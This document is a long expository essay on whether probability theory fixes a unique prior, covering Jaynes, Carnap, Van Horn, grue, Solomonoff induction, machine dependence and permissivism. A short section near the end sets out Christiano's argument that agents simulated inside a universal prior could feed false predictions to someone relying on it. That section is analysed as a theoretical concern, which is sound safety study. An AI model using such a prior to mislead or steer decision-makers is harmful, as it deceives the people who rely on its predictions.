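Jaynes derived Haldane's prior from a symmetry argument and used an example to defend its seemingly absurd result, certainty after one trial. If a pinch of an unknown chemical dissolves in water, a chemist will expect every other pinch to dissolve. The prior suits people who don't yet know whether both outcomes are possible. So Laplace, Jeffreys and Jaynes each used a principled argument to reach a different prior for an unknown chance. Jaynes could reply that the three priors represent different states of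 information, but someone who knows only that there is an unknown chance would still need to be told which state is theirs.

Jeffreys's recipe also depends on how the experimenter plans to collect the data. If the plan is to keep tossing until the first head, the Fisher information becomes 1/(f²(1 − f)), and the recipe gives a different prior. Suppose the first toss is heads. The person who planned a single toss now puts the chance of another head at 3/4, and the person who planned to stop at the first head puts it at 2/3. Both saw the same toss, and their plans had no effect on how the coin would land. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prior represents what somebody knows about the coin.

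### Carnap's inductive logic

Carnap hoped to derive probabilities from the structure of language. He considered a simple language with names for individuals and words for their properties. A *state description* gives the properties of each individual. A *structure description* gives only how many individuals have each property. For two balls that can each be white or black, there are four state descriptions and three structure descriptions, and one can spread probability evenly over either set.

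| Colours of the two balls | Equal weight on state descriptions | Equal weight on structure descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| White, white | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| White, black | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Black, black | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Second white, given first white | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The first method is the coin-flip reasoner's prior and the second is the inductive reasoner's. Carnap rejected the first because it amounts to a rule "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations". He preferred the second but did not claim it was the only adequate method.

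He later replaced it with a whole family, the *lambda continuum*. If there are m possible colours, and k of the n balls so far had a given colour, the probability that the next ball has it is

(k + λ/m) / (n + λ)

The number λ determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the initial symmetry between the colours. With two colours, λ = 2 gives Carnap's preferred method and λ = 1 gives the Jeffreys prior. In the limit of infinite λ, the reasoner learns nothing from the evidence.

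The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had already found a remarkable argument for this formula. Assume that the draws are exchangeable. Assume also that the probability of a colour depends only on the number of draws and the number of times that colour has come up. With three or more colours, these two conditions determine everything except λ. Symmetry reduces an enormous choice to the choice of one number, but it gives no reason to prefer one value of that number to another. (Hilary Putnam attacked the programme from a different direction, with an argument about what any computable rule can learn.)

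### Van Horn's uniqueness theorem

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, set out to extend propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to degrees of plausibility. Unlike Cox's theorem, his result also gives the numerical probabilities, so it seems to fix the prior.

Van Horn considers the plausibility of a query A given a premise X, where X contains *all* the background information. He makes four requirements, each modelled on a feature of ordinary logic:

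1. Replacing the premise or the query with something logically equivalent changes nothing.
2. Defining a new symbol as an abbreviation doesn't affect queries that don't mention it.
3. Adding a consistent premise on an unrelated subject, with no symbols in common, changes nothing.
4. If the premise implies that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

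From these he proves that plausibilities are probabilities, possibly on another scale, and that there is only one way to assign them. The probability of A given X is the fraction of the truth assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A. For example, suppose we know only that at least one of two lamps is on. This can happen in three ways, and the first lamp is on in two of them, so the probability that it is on is 2/3.

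The proof starts by defining a new symbol for each of the n truth assignments that satisfy the premise. The first two requirements then turn the problem into "exactly one of these n symbols is true; is it one of the first m?", so the plausibility can depend only on m and n. Adding an unrelated premise that can be true in k ways multiplies both numbers by k, so by the third requirement only the ratio m/n matters. The fourth requirement makes the plausibility strictly increase with that ratio.

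That last requirement includes regularity, which means that no possibility left open by one's information gets a probability of zero. One commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's forum post about the theorem, called this "a pretty strong assumption". Someone asked in reply what basis there could be for ruling out a possibility that one's information does not rule out. The reply is persuasive if the premise contains everything one knows.

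The unique assignment is Carnap's equal weight on state descriptions, which he rejected because a reasoner who uses it never learns from experience. Van Horn answers, following Jaynes, that Carnap left the prior information out of the premise. To recover the inductive reasoner's prior, Van Horn adds hidden variables. He assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses h₀, h₁, …, h_K is true, that each ball is in one of K hidden states, and that if h_k is true, the ball is white in k of those states. Counting truth assignments then gives each hypothesis equal weight, and gives white a probability of k/K if h_k is true. When K is large, this is close to a uniform prior over the unknown chance.

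All three people with the urn can therefore appeal to this theorem. The coin-flip reasoner's premise is empty, the inductive reasoner's is the one with hidden states, and the card-counting reasoner's is that exactly ten of the twenty balls are white. Van Horn also shows how to approximate any continuous prior over the unknown chance by building a suitable premise.

It is unconvincing to say, as a follower of Jaynes will, that the coin-flip and inductive reasoners have different information. Nobody has observed the hidden states, and the hypotheses h_k are evenly spaced because somebody chose to space them that way. Spacing them evenly in the square of the chance would give another premise and another prior, without any new observation. The theorem's real achievement is to prove that there is one correct function from premises to probabilities, but people who disagree about the prior can still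 disagree about the premise instead.

The choice of language matters here too. Van Horn proves that the probabilities stay the same under any change of vocabulary that matches the truth assignments one to one, so it doesn't matter, for instance, whether the basic symbols mean "x equals 3" or "x is at most 3". But the probabilities can change when the vocabulary draws finer distinctions. The probability of "the ball is white" is 1/2 if that is the only symbol, but it falls to 1/3 if the premise is that the ball is either white, red or blue. This premise implies neither that the ball is white nor that it isn't. It only divides "not white" into red and blue, and one could just as easily divide "white" into ivory and cream.

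The cube factory raises the same difficulty. Van Horn handles continuous quantities by dividing them into many small intervals and letting the number of intervals grow. If the intervals are equal in side length, the answer approaches 1/2, and if they are equal in volume, it approaches 1/8.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the most famous example of this dependence on language. Pick a future date, and call something *grue* if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If past cases support "all emeralds are green", why don't they equally support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue?

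The effect on the prior is easy to calculate for the urn. A ball is *blite* if it is one of the first nine drawn and is white, or if it is drawn later and is black. After nine white draws, all nine balls have also been blite. If the language's basic words are "blite" and "not blite", Carnap's preferred method, which puts equal weight on structure descriptions, gives a probability of 10/11 that the tenth ball is blite. But a blite tenth ball is black, so the probability of white is 1/11, whereas the same method with the ordinary words gave 10/11. Equal weight on state descriptions gives the same answer in both languages, but under that method earlier draws never change the probabilities for later ones.

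Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proved that this trade-off is general by showing that two conditions are inconsistent. The first is that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another without entailing or refuting either. The second is that the favouring relation treats all properties alike, meaning that the evidence favours neither hypothesis if swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged.

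Titelbaum's proof constructs a suitable language for any such evidence and hypotheses. The urn is a simple example. The evidence is that the first nine balls are white, or equivalently that they are blite. The hypotheses are that the tenth is white and that the tenth is blite. Swapping "white" with "blite" exchanges the hypotheses but leaves the evidence unchanged, so an even-handed method can't favour either hypothesis. Any method that learns from evidence must therefore favour some properties over others before there is any evidence. Titelbaum stresses that this applies as much to informal judgement as to formal rules.

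Many philosophers would reply that white is a *natural* property, in David Lewis's sense of one that marks a real similarity between things, while blite is not. Titelbaum accepts that there may be such properties, but asks how anyone could discover which they are. To find out from evidence, people need to know what the evidence favours, and that requires already knowing which properties are natural. He gives the example of chemists in Lavoisier's time, who had an old word, "phlogiston", and a new one, "oxygen". They couldn't interpret their evidence by relying on knowledge of which word referred to a real kind of thing, because that was what they were trying to find out.

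Perhaps people could adjust their list and their judgements about evidence together until the two fit. Titelbaum argues that either the result would then depend on where a person starts, or the adjustment process would itself favour some properties.

We also can't dismiss "blite" just because its definition mentions the order of the draws, since someone who grew up with "blite" would need to mention that order to define "white". Terms with such definitions can still support reliable predictions. Titelbaum points out that while he was a graduate student, "at home" applied to three different places in turn, yet one could safely predict that he would be at home at the end of the day.

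A better reply is that we can see whether a ball is white without knowing when it came out of the urn. This distinguishes the two words, but only for creatures with eyes like ours. "Odourless" also seems to describe a simple property, yet the substances that humans can and can't smell have almost nothing in common chemically.

Titelbaum admits he can't prove that it's impossible to know the right list of properties without evidence. He claims only that nobody has explained how people could. He also finds it hard to believe that there is a right list but nobody can tell what it is, because Copernicus's followers could tell that the evidence favoured them even though many of their astronomical categories were wrong. He concludes that what a body of evidence favours also depends on something about the person, such as their language or prior.

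A follower of Jaynes could still count a person's language as part of their information. Two people with the same evidence and the same language should then assign the same probabilities. This is consistent with everything Titelbaum proved, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about the two doctors. A subjective Bayesian already agrees that people with the same prior and the same evidence should reach the same conclusions. Titelbaum makes a similar observation about maximum entropy. He agrees with its users that scientists should apply it in the scientific language they already have, but adds that past experiments did not by themselves determine that language.

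### Default priors in statistics

Statisticians who use these methods often claim less for them than Jaynes did. Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, calls so-called objective priors *default* priors, and explains that they are objective in the sense that an algorithm determines them, rather than anybody's beliefs. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a rival approach, Jeffreys himself was trying to construct defaults that he could justify in other ways, rather than to describe ignorance with probabilities. The same review says there is still no general consensus about which default priors are right, or whether any are.

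A popular modern default is the *reference prior* of José Bernardo and James Berger. It is the prior that the data are expected to change the most, as measured by the divergence between prior and posterior. For a single well-behaved unknown, it equals the Jeffreys prior. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) notes that the reference prior often gives well-calibrated conclusions in large samples, so that an interval with 95% posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. This is a good reason to use it, even for someone who doesn't believe in a uniquely correct prior. The same source lists a limitation, which is that the prior depends on how many unknowns there are and how they are parameterized.

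For the same model, some of these recipes can give a usable answer while others don't. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, derived three objective priors for one statistical model. The Jeffreys and reference priors led to proper posteriors, but the maximal data information prior led to a posterior that can't be made to add up to 1, and so gives no probabilities. *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (2024) concludes that the choice of prior remains an open topic, and that no solution meets every criterion at once.

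Bickel thinks the usual defaults can also leave out relevant information. In his example, a mechanism inside a box builds shapes at random until it produces something close to a regular solid, which becomes a die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. The default prior gives each kind of die a probability of 1/5. But a die with more sides takes more coincidences to build, so Bickel multiplies each default probability by e^(−κS), where S is the entropy of a roll of that die, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With κ = 1, the four-sided die gets 37% and the twenty-sided die gets 7%. The number κ determines how strongly the prior favours simplicity, and his general principles do not fix its value. He derives the value 1 from an idealized model of how such distributions arise. He recommends having a default partly because it saves resources and can reduce worries about a conflict of interest.

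## The view that computability fixes the prior

Titelbaum showed that anyone who learns from experience must favour some patterns over others before there is any evidence. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity, had already proposed in 1964 to favour patterns that a short computer program can produce. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter is now its leading advocate. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls it a "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal choice" of prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that one can now argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". If so, the inductive and coin-flip reasoners both had the wrong prior.

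### Building the universal prior

A string of 0s and 1s can encode any record of observations. For the urn, 1 stands for white and 0 for black. A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate every other computer if it gets the right program. The one used here reads its program and prints its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of the program, the *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x.

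A given program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−L) over all the programs that make the machine print x. (To avoid double counting, the sum includes each program only up to the last bit that the machine reads before it completes x.)

Suppose that on some machine only two programs begin by printing nine whites. One is 8 bits long and prints white forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints nine whites, then black forever. Their weights are 1/256 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the chance that the tenth ball is white is 64/65, or about 98%. A real universal machine has infinitely many programs that do this, but the calculation has the same form.

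Solomonoff uses fair coin flips to choose the program, whereas the coin-flip reasoner used them to choose the colours. A regular sequence has a short program, so it comes up far more often than an irregular one.

Hutter also builds the prior as a mixture. Each hypothesis in it assigns probabilities to sequences, like the hypothesis that every ball has a 70% chance of being white. Hypothesis i gets the weight w(i) = 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If no program is the beginning of another, random coin tosses can produce at most one of them, so the weights add up to at most 1. The prior is the weighted average

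ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

where μᵢ(x) is the probability of x according to hypothesis i. The two constructions agree up to a constant factor. Hutter credits the idea of keeping every possible explanation to Epicurus, and the preference for simple ones to William of Ockham.

### What the prior guarantees

No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

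ξ(x) ≥ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

The mixture assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis i assigns it, a property called *dominance*. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives this fraction for M as 2^(−L), where L is the length of the code that makes the universal machine simulate the machine corresponding to the hypothesis.

Dominance limits how badly the predictor can do. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits. That is zero for a certain and correct forecast, and one bit for a forecast of 50%. Because the probabilities of successive outcomes multiply, the total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability of x. Taking logarithms of the inequality above gives

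−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

The predictor's total loss therefore never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log₂ w(i). For a hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to write down, the excess is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit each. If the hypothesis correctly predicts every outcome with certainty, the predictor can give the true outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times. But those failures could all come first, so someone forecasting one yes-or-no event a day might do no better than a coin for almost three years.

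The inductive reasoner has no such guarantee. If every ball is white, her total loss after n draws is log₂(n + 1), which is about 20 bits after a million draws and grows without limit. If the shortest program for "white forever" is 8 bits long, the universal predictor never loses more than 8 bits in total.

She also can't come to believe a strict generalization. After nine white balls, she gives a probability of only about 1% to another thousand in a row. If the draws never end, her credence that they will all be white remains zero however many white balls she sees. The universal prior assigns that hypothesis a positive probability, which can grow as more white balls are drawn.

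Hutter also argues that no other reasonable prior does much better. Suppose a rival prior has a program k bits long and gives some hypothesis a probability of 1/1,024. A code based on the rival prior can describe that hypothesis in about 10 bits, so the hypothesis has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 10 + k bits. The universal prior's guarantee is then at most about k bits worse than the rival's.

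He thinks the prior also avoids the cube factory problem. If a short program computes a cube's side, a slightly longer one computes its volume, so switching from one description to the other changes the weights by at most a constant factor.

Some of its predictions are odd. After n white balls, the probability of a black one is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This is below 1/n for most numbers, but it jumps when n has a short description. The predictor would assign a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576, which is 2^20, than on an ordinary day around then. Hutter admits this looks odd but doesn't find it completely absurd, since people feared software failures on 1 January 2000 for a related reason. The jumps add up to a finite total, so large ones must be rare.

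All this assumes that some computable hypothesis describes the data well. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, defends the assumption by arguing from physics that a finite region with finite energy has finite entropy and therefore a computable probability distribution. But physicists learned this from evidence, and the prior is supposed to come before the evidence. A better defence is that the predictor does almost as well in the long run as any algorithm, because the loss bound holds on every sequence, however nature produced it. Sterkenburg likens this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which says that induction will succeed if any method can.

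### Putnam's diagonal argument

The universal predictor is not an algorithm, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this limit on computable predictors in a 1963 attack on Carnap.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of white and black balls that it predicts badly. Each ball in the sequence is the colour to which the predictor gives a probability below 1/2, or white if both colours get exactly 1/2. This rule is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the next colour a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per ball forever, while a program that contains the rule has zero loss.

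The inductive reasoner first gives white a probability of 1/2, so the recipe makes the first ball white. She then gives white 2/3, so the second ball is black. That brings her back to 1/2, so the third is white. The sequence that defeats her alternates between white and black forever. The recipe would produce a different computable sequence to defeat a cleverer predictor that noticed the alternation.

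The universal prior learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no computer, however fast, can calculate its predictions. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that hasn't yet printed x ever will.

### Levin's retreat

Levin responded by weakening the demand for computability until a universal predictor could satisfy it. A similar move works in the theory of computable functions. Suppose a computer could list all the programs that turn every whole number into a whole number, and let f(i, x) be the output of program i on input x. Then g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 is computable, but it differs from program i on input i, so no program on the list computes it. A computer can produce a larger list that also includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the contradiction then disappears because g has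 no value where f(x, x) has none.

Levin likewise admitted hypotheses whose programs may get stuck. If a program prints three whites and then runs forever without printing anything more, the probability of three whites exceeds the combined probability of "three whites, then white" and "three whites, then black", so the assignment is a *semi-measure* rather than a probability function. He also required only that the assignment be *semi-computable*, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that rise towards the true value. For M(x), the computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−L) whenever one of length L prints x. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how far it is below the true value.

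M belongs to the class of semi-computable semi-measures and dominates every member of it. M therefore appears to be the kind of predictor Putnam had ruled out, one that belongs to the class for which it is universal.

However, the predictions are not even semi-computable. The chance that the next ball is white, given x, is M(x followed by white) divided by M(x). The computer's estimates of both numbers rise as it runs, so the estimated ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Hutter first proved that no other procedure can approach the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Suppose some procedure could. We draw white balls until its rising estimate for another white passes 1/2, which must happen eventually because "white forever" is a computable sequence and the predictor learns all of those. Then we draw a black ball, and we repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence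 is computable, but the predictor gives white a probability above 1/2 before every black ball. It therefore fails to learn this sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

A computer can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, though they may move away from it first. Sterkenburg considers a forecaster who has to answer today and must decide when to stop the calculation. If a computable rule makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecaster is no longer following an algorithm. Widening the class again to include everything a computer can approach in the limit doesn't help, because versions of the same arguments work at each higher level.

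Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Solomonoff preferred to call his prior a "gold standard", an ideal that real methods can approximate. This answer is good enough for the question of whether there is one correct prior, since a prior could be correct even if nobody could calculate it. The view would face a more serious problem if there were many universal priors and no way to choose among them.

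### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so each universal machine has its own universal prior. The usual reassurance is the *invariance theorem*. If U and V are universal machines, some fixed string of c bits makes U simulate V. Putting this string in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U, so complexities on U exceed those on V by at most c bits. U's prior therefore gives every sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's prior gives it. The same holds in the other direction with a different constant.

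The theorem puts no limit on the size of the constants. Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If we toss a coin a million times, an ordinary machine will almost certainly have no short program for the resulting string and will give it a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). But we can build a second machine that prints the string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

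The same trick works on the urn. A rigged machine could print nine whites followed by black forever if its first bit is 0, and otherwise behave like an ordinary machine. This in effect makes "blite" a built-in word. Suppose the ordinary machine gives nine whites a probability of 1%. The rigged machine then gives nine whites 50.5% and ten whites at most 0.5%, so after nine white balls it gives the tenth less than a 1% chance of being white.

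Yet the loss bound hardly distinguishes between the two machines. The rigged prior gives every sequence at least half the probability that the ordinary one does, so its total loss is at most one bit greater. A guarantee about total loss can hold for both priors even when they make opposite predictions about the next ball.

Sterkenburg explains that whether the constant matters depends on whether the machines or the data are fixed first. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per observation shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But once the sequence is fixed, choosing different machines can make the difference arbitrarily large. Someone with a particular body of evidence is in this second situation. Hutter says he considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A constant of 2^30 bits, about a billion, would allow a predictor to do badly on its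 first billion yes-or-no observations.

Constants also weaken Hutter's response to the cube factory. The conflicting answers in that example differed by at most a factor of four, or only two bits, so a guarantee that holds only up to a constant factor can't be used to choose between them.

Sterkenburg proved one version of a *representation theorem*, which shows that the priors that come from universal machines are exactly the mixtures that give computable, positive weights to every semi-computable semi-measure. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing weights for the hypotheses, a choice the theory was supposed to make for us. Computability determines which hypotheses to include but leaves their relative weights open.

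Averaging over all the machines does not solve the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages produce the same class of priors. The average also needs a weight for each machine, so the original problem recurs in the choice of weights.

### The search for a privileged machine

Müller looked for a natural way to weight the machines, starting from the fact that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because it has to be given the random string.

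He turned this into a random walk, which starts at any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. The machine then behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one, and the walk moves to that one. (If a bit would stop the machine from being able to imitate every other machine, the walk uses the other bit.) If the walk spent a fixed fraction of its time at each machine in the long run, those fractions could serve as the weights, and a machine that is hard to imitate would get a small weight.

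Müller proved that no such fractions exist. There is an endless chain of machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly, so the walk can follow the chain forever. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each one imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

The walk settles down for some restricted sets of machines, but one then has to choose the set. Müller showed that renaming the outputs by a computable rule turns any suitable set into another just as good. This is the same kind of symmetry as exchanging "white" and "blite". He argues that any other attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity. His proof covers only his own construction, but Titelbaum's theorem is a reason to expect he is right.

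Özkural breaks the symmetry by proposing the universe itself as the reference machine. He measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. A device of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV). A device that favours "blite" would presumably need extra parts to keep track of the draws, so this proposal might justify our preference for "white".

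Özkural concedes that physicists don't yet have a complete description of the universe at this level, and that such a low-level machine is impractical for everyday problems without a great deal of added background knowledge. Solomonoff had also considered an objective machine, but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

The proposal also leaves choices open. Özkural suggests λ = 1 as the unbiased value but allows that a smaller one may be preferable, and he offers six alternatives to volume based on energy and action. Using the laws of physics to set the prior may be sensible, but it already relies on centuries of evidence, so the prior isn't derived from the theory of computation.

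Other writers accept the ambiguity. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can coordinate on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their favourite languages and count the translators as background information. Sharing a machine would make results comparable, but agreeing on it wouldn't make its prior correct, just as agreeing on the metre doesn't make it the correct unit of length.

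*Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness, but the chance that the tenth ball is white varies from one machine to another, so the theory then makes no prediction about it.

Hutter, and later Rathmanner and Hutter, reply that prior knowledge makes the choice of machine matter less. When we predict the colour of a tenth ball from the first nine, we also use the great deal we know about balls, urns and the people who fill them. Hutter suggests putting all our scientific knowledge y in front of the new observations x and predicting from the combined string. This string is far longer than the program needed to translate between any two reasonable machines, so the predictions should depend less on which machine we choose.

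This is a good answer to someone who wants to know whether to worry about choosing between two familiar programming languages. It doesn't show that the universal prior is unique. For any body of knowledge, however large, one can build a machine that reproduces all of it from a short program and then prints something bizarre. Hutter excludes such machines with the word "reasonable", and the theory doesn't define that word. His reply also changes the subject a little, from the prior to what people should believe after they have learned most of science. (The philosopher Sven Neth has argued that this kind of appeal to long-run agreement conflicts with the use of computable approximations.)

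### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Many people find the universal prior attractive because it seems to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, and the resulting predictor provably learns every computable pattern. It doesn't follow that the predictor learns them because of its bias toward simplicity.

Sterkenburg argues that this is a mistake, and that the loss bound depends only on dominance. Its derivation used only the fact that w(i) is positive, so it would still hold if a simple hypothesis swapped weights with one a million bits long. The representation theorem supports the same conclusion about M. One can replace the fair coin that generates the programs with any of a wide range of other computable random processes and still get the same class of priors, although a program's probability then no longer depends only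 on its length.

He also questions whether "simple" has a definite meaning here. Any probability assignment corresponds to a code in which likelier things have shorter descriptions, so every predictor assigns higher probability to what is simple in some code. This holds for the rigged machine too, but in its language "nine whites, then black forever" has one of the shortest descriptions.

A defender can point out that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. At most a thousand hypotheses can each have a probability of a thousandth or more, since the total can't exceed 1. There are infinitely many programs, so all sufficiently long ones must have very small probabilities. But a prior can meet this requirement and still favor longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of a billion bits, so the requirement doesn't justify the preferences that scientists actually have.

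Hutter's comparison with rival priors is a better defence. The weights 2^(−K) give every hypothesis a guarantee nearly as good as any that a rival prior with a short program can offer. But "nearly" again means up to a constant, and which programs count as short again depends on the machine. The result implies that the predictor will learn quickly if the truth is simple in the chosen language, and may learn slowly if it isn't. Whether the truth is simple in that language depends on the world, and the result doesn't imply that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

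Sterkenburg also finds little practical guidance in the advice to build learning systems that approximate the universal prior. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and limit its running time so that the method counts as an approximation. The advice therefore rules out no computable method until one adds a preference for particular machines or approximations. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to argue about those preferences directly, as assumptions about what kinds of data to expect.

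### Could someone manipulate the prior?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior may favour hypotheses containing agents who try to influence its predictions. A short program might describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. Even if this takes an enormous time, the program loses no weight, because the prior penalizes length but not running time. These beings might work out that somebody in another universe makes important decisions using the universal prior. They could then make their own universe output exactly what that person has observed so far, followed by a false continuation that serves their purposes. If the program for their universe, together with instructions for finding the output, is shorter than the correct program for the person's observations, it gets more weight, and past data can't reduce this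 advantage. One reply is that the beings must choose which of many possible people to target, which reduces the weight on any one deception. But the correct program also needs bits to specify where in its universe the observer is. Another reply is that anyone who takes seriously the idea that we might live in a simulation faces a similar worry, whatever their prior. That seems right, though the universal prior makes the worry more serious by ignoring running time, and penalizing slow programs could reduce it. Nobody has calculated the lengths of the competing programs, and the result would depend on the choice of machine.

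## The view that no single prior is correct

Carnap's symmetries do not determine the value of λ, and Solomonoff's programs leave the choice of machine open. One can keep looking for a principle that would settle these choices, or conclude that none exists and that no single prior is correct.

People who think no single prior is correct don't all mean the same thing. Some think several priors are equally rational, so a person may start from any of them. Others think a person with little evidence should have a set of priors rather than choose one. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has suggested that a prior expresses what a person cares about, which would make it no more true or false than a preference.

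### Several rational priors

The *uniqueness thesis* is the claim that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational set of credences, and *permissivism* is its denial. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems they can do so without anyone being irrational.

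A defender of uniqueness can reply that no two palaeontologists have quite the same evidence. Schoenfield answers that they learn about dinosaurs from the same books and papers. Their other experiences differ, but if those differences counted as evidence about dinosaurs, a philosopher who had shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio might be better informed about dinosaurs than a palaeontologist.

She also finds the precision of uniqueness hard to believe. If uniqueness is true, everyone with her evidence ought to have one exact credence that more than 300 elephants exist, and there is an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that one must see before believing that all ravens are black. General advice such as "infer the best explanation" doesn't determine these numbers, so they would have to be brute facts. Hutter could reply that the universal prior does determine them, but only after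 somebody has chosen a machine.

Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, distinguishes extreme permissivists, who allow every coherent prior, from moderate ones, who allow more than one but not all. He thinks that the link between credence and known chances is already a strong reason to reject the extreme view. He also shows that, for a Bayesian, uniqueness amounts to two separate claims:

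- **Agent Uniqueness:** each possible reasoner has only one permissible prior.
- **Permission Parity:** the same priors are permissible for all possible reasoners.

To see why, imagine a reasoner who has just come into existence and has no evidence. Uniqueness gives this reasoner one permissible prior, and gives every other such reasoner the same one. Conversely, if everyone must start from the same prior, conditionalization takes everyone with the same evidence to the same credences. (Meacham sets aside evidence that had a prior probability of zero.)

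A permissivist can therefore accept Agent Uniqueness and reject only Permission Parity. Each person would then have exactly one permissible prior, but which one could depend on something about them, such as their language. Any freedom has to be in the choice of prior, since a Bayesian who already has one can't choose among several credences after reading the evidence.

In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits both believing a claim and disbelieving it, and you have two pills, one that causes belief and one that causes disbelief. If both attitudes are rational, why study the evidence instead of swallowing a pill at random? Studying seems much more likely to lead to the truth, but White thinks a permissivist can't explain why.

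Schoenfield answers that people weigh evidence by *epistemic standards*, which for a Bayesian can be a prior, and that part of having a standard is expecting it to lead to the truth. Someone therefore has a reason to refuse a pill that would give her a belief that conflicts with her standards. She also has a reason to refuse a pill that would change her standards to fit the new belief, because she expects the new standards to be less reliable than her present ones.

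The urn gives a numerical version. After nine white balls, the inductive reasoner has credence 10/11 that the next ball is white, and the coin-flip reasoner has credence 1/2. Suppose that a random pill gives a person one of these two credences. Each reasoner can calculate the Brier penalty to expect, using their own probabilities:

| | Inductive reasoner expects | Coin-flip reasoner expects |
|---|---|---|
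| Credence 10/11 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Credence 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random pill | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each expects to do best by keeping their present credence, even if they both accept that the other is rational.

This answers White's question about the pills, but it doesn't show that either reasoner's standards are any good. The gambler who expects black after a run of whites would also refuse the pill. Schoenfield admits that nobody, including defenders of uniqueness, can justify their standards without using them. She is right, although defenders of uniqueness don't have to concede that the rival standards are just as rational. In *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, Simpson argues that her reply fails but that a different appeal to standards can succeed.

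A moderate permissivist also has to say which standards are permissible. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* (2023) criticizes permissivists for looking for counterexamples to uniqueness without explaining how far permission extends. A 2008 blog post, *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, considers judging priors by whether they lead to true beliefs. The prior that leads to the most truth gives every truth a credence of 1, but someone born with it would be lucky rather than rational. We might therefore require a prior to do well in any situation that could easily have arisen, but we need a prior to judge which situations those are before there is any evidence. The author ends up using their own prior to judge others, but suspects that many different priors are equally rational.

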